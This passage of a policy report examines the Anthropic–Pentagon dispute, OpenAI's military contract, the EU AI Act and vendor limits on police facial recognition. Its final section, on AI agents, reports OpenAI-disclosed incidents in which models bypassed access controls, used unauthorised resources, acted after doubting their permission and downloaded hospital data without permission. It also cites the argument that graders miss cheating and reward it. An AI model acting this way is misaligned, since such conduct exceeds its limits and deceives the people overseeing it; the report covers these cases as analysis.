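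Judge Lin called these limits "purely contractual". Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

Anthropic also trains Claude to decline some requests, but that would do little to enforce the surveillance ban. An analyst might ask the model to match names across two lists or summarise where a phone has been. Those are ordinary tasks, and a single request may not show whether it is part of one terrorism case or a programme covering millions of people.

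### From negotiation to exclusion

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

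Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from defence contracts, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were contradictory because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

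Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, described the company in a memo as an unacceptable security threat. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

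### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Challenges to actions under each go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

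Judge Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the case under the first statute. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that the company had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what the statute allowed.

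A federal appeals court in Washington heard the other case. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. In the majority opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether it would perform when needed.

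Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and turned against it only when it refused the new term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

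The two courts described the same incidents differently. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the overseas operation while talking to a software supplier, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, but better evidence for the narrower worry that a vendor might dispute a use while an operation is under way.

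Signing the Pentagon's term would not have removed the risk of refusals either, because refusals come from training. The Pentagon would still have had to test the model for them before deployment, as it already did.

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept a vendor's limits. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, so even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from any company that doesn't agree to all lawful uses.

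### Where the case stands in December 2026

Judge Lin's ruling did not affect the designation under the second statute. Michael said afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against her ruling.

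On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have followed.

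The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September, officials expected to have moved all classified AI work to other models by October.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that military AI use should be accountable to voters, who can remove a president, and to Congress, which can forbid a use of AI, and neither chose Anthropic's terms. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that "military authority and operational control" belong to the president and the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that a vendor who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

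The uncertainty is a problem because a term like "mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary, and an officer under attack cannot wait for a lawyer to interpret it. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But even an exception offered in good faith would have made a military decision depend on the company's answer.

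Anthropic had a different argument for each ban. It opposed using Claude in autonomous weapons because it did not think the model was reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Testing could eventually prove this wrong, since it is a claim about performance.

It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was "not written to address". American agencies can buy records of people's movements from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data and had allowed staff to search the American portion five times in two and a half years. Analysts can examine only a few people by hand. A model could combine such records into profiles of millions, even though each purchase might still be legal, and a better model would make this problem worse.

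Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in late February 2026 that the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement. If so, the bans would have restricted it little in practice, and it objected mainly to letting a supplier set them. But the two sides may still disagree about what counts as surveillance when the data is for sale.

Congress could close that gap for every vendor, whereas Anthropic's ban lasted only as long as its contract. The company's case is therefore strongest as an argument for a temporary limit until Congress acts.

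### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Without a vendor's ban, the main limit on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits such weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

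The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person need not approve each shot. For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy radar transmitters in a ten-kilometre square over the next hour. The drone may pick its own targets with nobody watching, because the commander exercised judgment in choosing the area, the time and the type of target. The directive requires the drone to stay within those limits, or else break off or ask for further instructions. Anthropic's ban would probably have kept Claude from running this drone even if the Pentagon had approved it.

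Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers consider whether the weapon has passed realistic tests and can avoid unintended attacks. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles.

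The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review. The same office issued the directive, so it can exempt one weapon or change the rule for all of them. The Pentagon would find it harder to change the rule quietly than Homeland Security did to take down its face recognition directive, because Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to Directive 3000.09 to the defence committees within 30 days.

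The directive is about weapons, so its review may not cover a language model that only suggests targets. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions. An officer who accepts each suggestion within seconds still formally makes the final decision, but the face-matching experiments described earlier give reason to doubt that such an officer would catch many errors. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered this use either.

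### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth excluded Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also protected limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It published excerpts from the contract.

The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much this forbids depends on the Pentagon's own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but does not require a person to control each strike, so the clause would apparently allow the radar drone once the reviewers had approved it.

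At first, the surveillance clause mostly listed existing laws. After criticism, the two sides added in early March that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new text mentions commercially acquired data, which addresses much of Amodei's concern. But it begins by referring to applicable law, so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing the law allows. The word "intentionally" may also exclude information about Americans that analysts gather while investigating foreigners.

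OpenAI relies more on technical limits than Anthropic did. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. Cloud-only access makes it hard to run the model on a drone that must work without a connection, though a model in a data centre could still send instructions to a connected drone. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business. Still, filters, like trained refusals, have difficulty recognising surveillance from individual requests.

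| | Anthropic's terms, to February 2026 | OpenAI's agreement, as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass domestic surveillance | Banned by contract | Intentional domestic surveillance banned by contract, with reference to existing law |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned by contract | Banned only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Technical limits | The model's training | The model's training, cloud access and OpenAI's filters |
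| What the vendor can see | No prompts or risk scores | Some use, through filters and cleared staff, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI also says its contract preserves the legal and policy standards in force when it was signed, even if the government later relaxes them. The published text supports this only in part. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, but the weapons clause refers to "Department policy", which could mean whatever policy is in force at the time.

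### What an outsider could verify

Nobody outside the government could have checked whether the Pentagon obeyed Anthropic's bans, so the company could learn of a breach only by asking or being told. In his memo, Michael counted one such question against the company, listing among his reasons that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. Other vendors now have a commercial reason not to ask how the Pentagon uses their products.

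OpenAI's cleared staff may be able to see a breach, but secrecy rules would generally stop them from describing it in public. The company says it could end the contract if the Pentagon violated it. Outsiders might notice that the service had ended but not learn why. They also have only excerpts of the contract, so they cannot tell whether an unpublished clause weakens the published ones.

The text of Directive 3000.09 is public, so anyone can compare its versions. The Pentagon does not routinely publish which weapons have passed the senior review or how often the deputy secretary has waived it. Congress has required annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which gives the defence committees a way to ask about reviews and waivers. The Pentagon could publish yearly totals of reviews, approvals and waivers without naming any weapon.

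Surveillance would be harder to audit. An inspector general with the right clearances could draw a random sample of prompts from the classified systems and publish the number that sought information about Americans without a lawful case behind them. If a sample of 3,000 contained none, the inspector could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 1 in 1,000. But a single prompt can set a model searching the records of millions of people, so the inspector would also have to examine the largest searches individually and check which databases the Pentagon had connected to the model.

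## Arguments for and against leaving general-purpose AI to its deployers

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set limits on how a general-purpose model is used, and the same question comes up whenever an organisation buys one. A hospital, a bank and a police force may all use the same model. One option is to let each deployer write its own limits, with few restrictions from the developer or the law.

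### The argument for deployers

The argument has three premises:

- A deployer knows the setting its staff work in better than the developer does.
- Managers, courts and voters can hold a deployer and its staff to account.
- A deployer can forbid uses that the developer never foresaw.

If all three are true, the deployer has the knowledge, the motive and the power to set sensible limits.

Detroit's police rules support the premise that deployers know their own setting better than software companies do. The rules govern how officers build a photo lineup and who may view it, which a software company is unlikely to know much about. But a deployer that knows its setting well may still not know what its staff do with AI, as GAO found at most of the federal agencies it examined in 2021. Detroit's detectives had also always known how they held lineups, yet Detroit adopted its lineup rule only after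 three wrongful arrests.

Defenders of the Pentagon's position relied mainly on accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. Anne Kirkpatrick, the New Orleans police superintendent, made a similar case for a camera system run by the city instead of a private network. This argument holds best when someone outside the organisation can discover a breach and act on it. In Detroit, Robert Williams found out how police had identified him, and his settlement lets him return to federal court. San Francisco knew of the forbidden requests but imposed no consequences on its police.

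Deployers can respond quickly to unforeseen uses. Los Angeles police blocked Clearview's website on the day they learned that employees had been trying it, and a developer would rarely hear of a local problem that quickly. But deployers fail to foresee things too. The New Orleans police policy restricted direct requests to other public agencies but did not cover private groups such as Project NOLA.

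Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties among the companies that build a model, those that fine-tune it, those that integrate it into products and those that deploy it. He draws on principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. These principles only partly favour letting an employer set the limits on an office chatbot. The employer controls which tasks staff give the chatbot and benefits from the work, but the developer controls how the model behaves and also benefits.

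### The argument against

The opposing argument has four premises:

- Deployers gain from using AI, so they have weak incentives to restrain it.
- The records that would reveal a breach are often missing.
- So many organisations use a general-purpose model that some will be careless.
- Much of the harm falls on outsiders, who have no say in the rules.

Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight rests partly on the same doubts about officials' incentives.

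A deployer's incentive to follow its own rules depends on who would suffer from a breach. An employer that forbids staff to paste trade secrets into a chatbot is protecting itself, whereas a detective who corroborates a facial recognition match is protecting a stranger and may lose her only suspect. Deployers are therefore likely to follow rules that protect their own secrets more closely than rules that protect other people's liberty. Even a strong incentive may not be enough, since Sullivan & Cromwell had every reason to avoid false citations and still filed them. Outsiders can strengthen a weak incentive, as bad publicity and a lawsuit probably did in Detroit.

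Missing records are also a problem in companies preparing for European law, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most mid-sized companies have record-retention policies, but they often cannot prove that those policies cover the AI systems in question. Some also offer an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight, when they need to show who reviewed the output and what that person did when the system behaved abnormally. Legislators can correct this by requiring records, as California did when it made police keep the first draft of any AI-assisted report.

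How much the number of deployers matters depends on the harm. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model and 99% reliably prevent a particular misuse, leaving ten that do not. If the misuse is sending customers careless letters, local rules have prevented nearly all the harm. If it is getting help with a weapon that could kill thousands, one failure could be a disaster, so the developer has good reason to block the use for everyone. But separate rules also limit the effect of mistakes, because a bad local rule affects one organisation, while a fault in a shared system affects all its users, as the biased algorithm in Britain's national police database did.

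The premise about outsiders also weakens the claim that voters hold deployers to account. Police jailed Jalil Richardson after a wrong match by the Jacksonville sheriff's office, but he lived in another state and could not vote in the sheriff's election.

Most of these objections apply to developers as well. A developer earns more when customers use its model more, and outsiders cannot vote for its executives either. Evidence that deployers are unreliable is a stronger argument for legal duties that neither can waive than for relying on developers, because it does not show that developers would do better.

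### When staff skip more than one check

A defender of local rules could reply that a good policy has several checks, so one can catch what another misses. Extra checks help less, though, if staff tend to skip them all in the same cases.

In an earlier example, staff reviewed two-thirds of the wrong candidates that a face search produced and caught half of those they reviewed. Suppose the policy also requires a second check, such as looking for other evidence. Staff do this in half of all cases, and it catches 90% of the wrong candidates it covers. The table applies these invented rates to 600 wrong candidates. It compares independent omissions with linked ones, where everyone who skips the first check also skips the second.

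| Checks made | Independent: candidates | Independent: pass | Linked: candidates | Linked: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| First only | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Second only | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 200 | 10 | 300 | 15 |
| Total | 600 | 220 | 600 | 265 |

About 37 in every 100 wrong candidates pass if staff skip the two checks independently, and about 44 if the omissions are linked. Compliance with each rule is the same either way, 67% for the first check and 50% for the second, so an auditor who reported only those rates would miss the difference. To find the 200 candidates that nobody checked, the auditor would need records of which checks staff made in each case.

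A detective who skips one check is likely to skip others. If she gets a match from a friend in another department, she avoids all of her own department's checks, and if she is in a hurry, she may skip any that take time.

If staff made both checks every time, 5 in 100 wrong matches would pass. If they always made the second check, the search for other evidence, but still skipped the first in a third of cases, about 7 would pass. On these figures, a department with little time should put most of its effort into getting detectives to make that search. Nobody has measured how many wrong matches the search catches in practice, so the 90% figure may be far too high.

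### How the EU divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives legal duties to both providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in policing and recruitment. The provider, usually the developer, must make oversight possible, and the deployer must carry it out.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, sets out the provider's duties. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both.

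The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The article leaves them free to organise their own staff and resources, so a local use policy would still determine much of how they meet these duties.

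Both articles have special rules for facial recognition. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border agencies if they consider it disproportionate. Under Article 26, police who search retrospectively for a suspect need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an authority whose decisions can be independently reviewed. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. That exception could cover most of the American searches described earlier, which began with a picture of an unknown person.

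Article 26 also forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely" on a match, wording that is open to the same arguments as the St. Louis rule. The European rule on records is stronger, because police must document every use in the case file and deployers must report their use to regulators each year. Such case files would have helped an auditor in Los Angeles or Detroit, though the article does not require police to record what other evidence they had before an arrest.

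None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left Articles 14 and 26 as they were but delayed them:

| Systems | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as facial recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

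A European police force that keeps its present software without major design changes could therefore have until 2030 to comply. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems. The amendments also softened the duty to train staff. Deployers must take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

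Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that do not meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. Those obligations concern the model and do not determine what a particular employer may do with it.

A general-purpose chatbot can become high-risk when a deployer gives it a new purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, the deployer then takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by supplying technical documentation and explaining known limitations. The 2026 text removes this duty if the provider has clearly barred customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the vendor's terms could therefore leave an employer legally responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

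### What Amazon and Microsoft can enforce

Amazon and Microsoft restrict police use of facial recognition in their terms. In June 2020, Amazon stopped police departments from using the face comparison feature of its Rekognition service in criminal investigations. The moratorium was still in the May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, with an exception for finding missing people.

The same terms set conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in a criminal investigation. A trained person must make any decision that could affect someone's civil liberties, based on their own examination of the identification evidence. The agency must also publish a description of how it uses the technology and what safeguards it has. Because the moratorium refers only to "police departments", a federal agency could argue that it only has to meet the conditions. When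 Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered the FBI, a spokesperson replied that the company had not relaxed the moratorium and that nothing the Department of Justice had disclosed showed the FBI violating it.

AWS relies on the agency to carry out these conditions. For an example of suitable training, it refers customers to the US Department of Justice's policy template, which American police have used to write their own rules. AWS's terms also don't require any corroboration beyond the identification evidence.

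Outsiders have trouble checking whether a vendor keeps its promises. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* describes a British lawsuit in which a former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged that Amazon had sold Rekognition services to UK law enforcement. Amazon said it had kept its moratorium.

A vendor can forbid one particular use of a general-purpose model. The April 2025 code of conduct for Microsoft's business AI services bans facial recognition "by or for" state and local police in the United States. It also forbids police anywhere to use real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The words "or for" cover a private group that runs searches on a police department's behalf, whereas New York's rule on "use" does not clearly cover such a group. Quartz reported that Microsoft had earlier added a similar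 ban to the terms of its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's language models.

Microsoft can require customers to register for some services, monitor for abuse and cut off anyone who breaks its code of conduct. It may learn from registration that a customer is a police department, but it is less likely to learn that a contractor is uploading photographs for one. Privacy promises also limit what a vendor can look for. AWS tells customers that it will search their stored face data only at their direction, to run the service or to comply with the law.

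A vendor may learn of a breach from the press, as a case outside policing shows. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was keeping intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft (2025) said its standard terms prohibited storing data obtained through mass surveillance of civilians, and it opened a formal review. The following month, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith also defended the company's right to choose what it offers customers.

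Microsoft acted within two months, much faster than most lawsuits, but only after journalists had found the problem. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which summarised The Guardian's reporting, intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. A vendor that stops supplying a customer cannot stop a competitor from taking over. American police have likewise continued to use other companies' software for facial recognition searches during Amazon's moratorium.

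### How far face searches predict the use of general-purpose models

Facial recognition searches are unusually easy to regulate and count. Virginia's model policy can list fourteen permitted uses because the software does only one thing. Los Angeles police made 380 searches on the county system in three months, few enough for the department's inspectors to examine every one. Staff in a large office could send a chatbot that many requests in a morning, for anything from a translation to advice on dismissing an employee. No employer could list every permitted use, and a reviewer would need different skills to check a translation, a contract and a computer program.

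Other differences make general-purpose models easier to contain. Most office tasks cannot lead to a stranger being jailed. A language model can refuse some improper requests, while face-search software will compare any usable photograph. If the employer controls the tool, its log also contains the text of each request, which usually reveals more about the purpose than a photograph does.

The compliance rates from policing should therefore not be applied to offices. How often Los Angeles officers completed their forms is weak evidence of how many accountants obey a chatbot policy. The reasons people break rules probably carry over better, since staff are more likely to skip a check when it takes time and nobody would notice, whatever the software is used for. The unreviewed drafts from two judges' chambers give some independent support for this, though known failures cannot show how often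 ordinary staff follow the rules.

### When the user is an AI agent

Most local use policies assume that an employee operates the AI. An AI agent, however, carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, running programs and sending messages, with little or no human intervention. If an employee asks an agent to identify someone in a photograph and the agent sends it to an outside face-search service, the employee could say that she never "used" facial recognition. A policy can prevent this argument by making the person who assigns a task responsible for every step the agent takes.

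AI agents also change how an organisation enforces its rules. A detective may obey because she could lose her job or face prosecution, but an employer cannot discipline software. The employer can instead withhold passwords, block websites and require a person to approve any step that would be hard to undo. Microsoft leaves much of this supervision to the deployer. Its code of conduct requires customers who build autonomous systems to have adequate controls for monitoring them and intervening, especially when an action is sensitive or irreversible.

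Recent OpenAI disclosures give reason to doubt that written instructions are enough. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases in which its models disregarded instructions or took unauthorised actions. In some, a model bypassed access controls or used resources its testers had not given it. Sometimes the model's written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, and it went ahead anyway.

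The cases Forlini describes arose in OpenAI's own testing and research, so they do not show how often agents break a customer's rules. But although OpenAI had built the models and could read their reasoning, it took months to discover or disclose most of the incidents. An ordinary employer would usually have less information and less expertise.

Forlini cites an essay by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who argues that automated graders can miss cheating during training and reward it, which makes a model more likely to cheat again. An employer can restrict what an agent built on such a model can access, but usually only the developer can correct the training. The argument for leaving limits to deployers is therefore weaker for agents than for tools that an employee operates step by step.

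One advantage for deployers is that they can test whether an agent follows a rule by putting it through the same situation 1,000 times on a copy of their systems, which they could never do with an employee. If the agent never broke the rule, they could be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such cases, provided that it behaved the same way in real work. That could still mean up to 300 breaches in 100,000 cases, and an agent can get through that many far faster than an employee.

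An agent's actions are also easy to log automatically, which would give an auditor a complete list of uses. No such list exists when staff use chatbots on their own phones. A person or a program would still have to recognise the breaches in the log. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission, and the automated grader marked some of the model's responses as correct.
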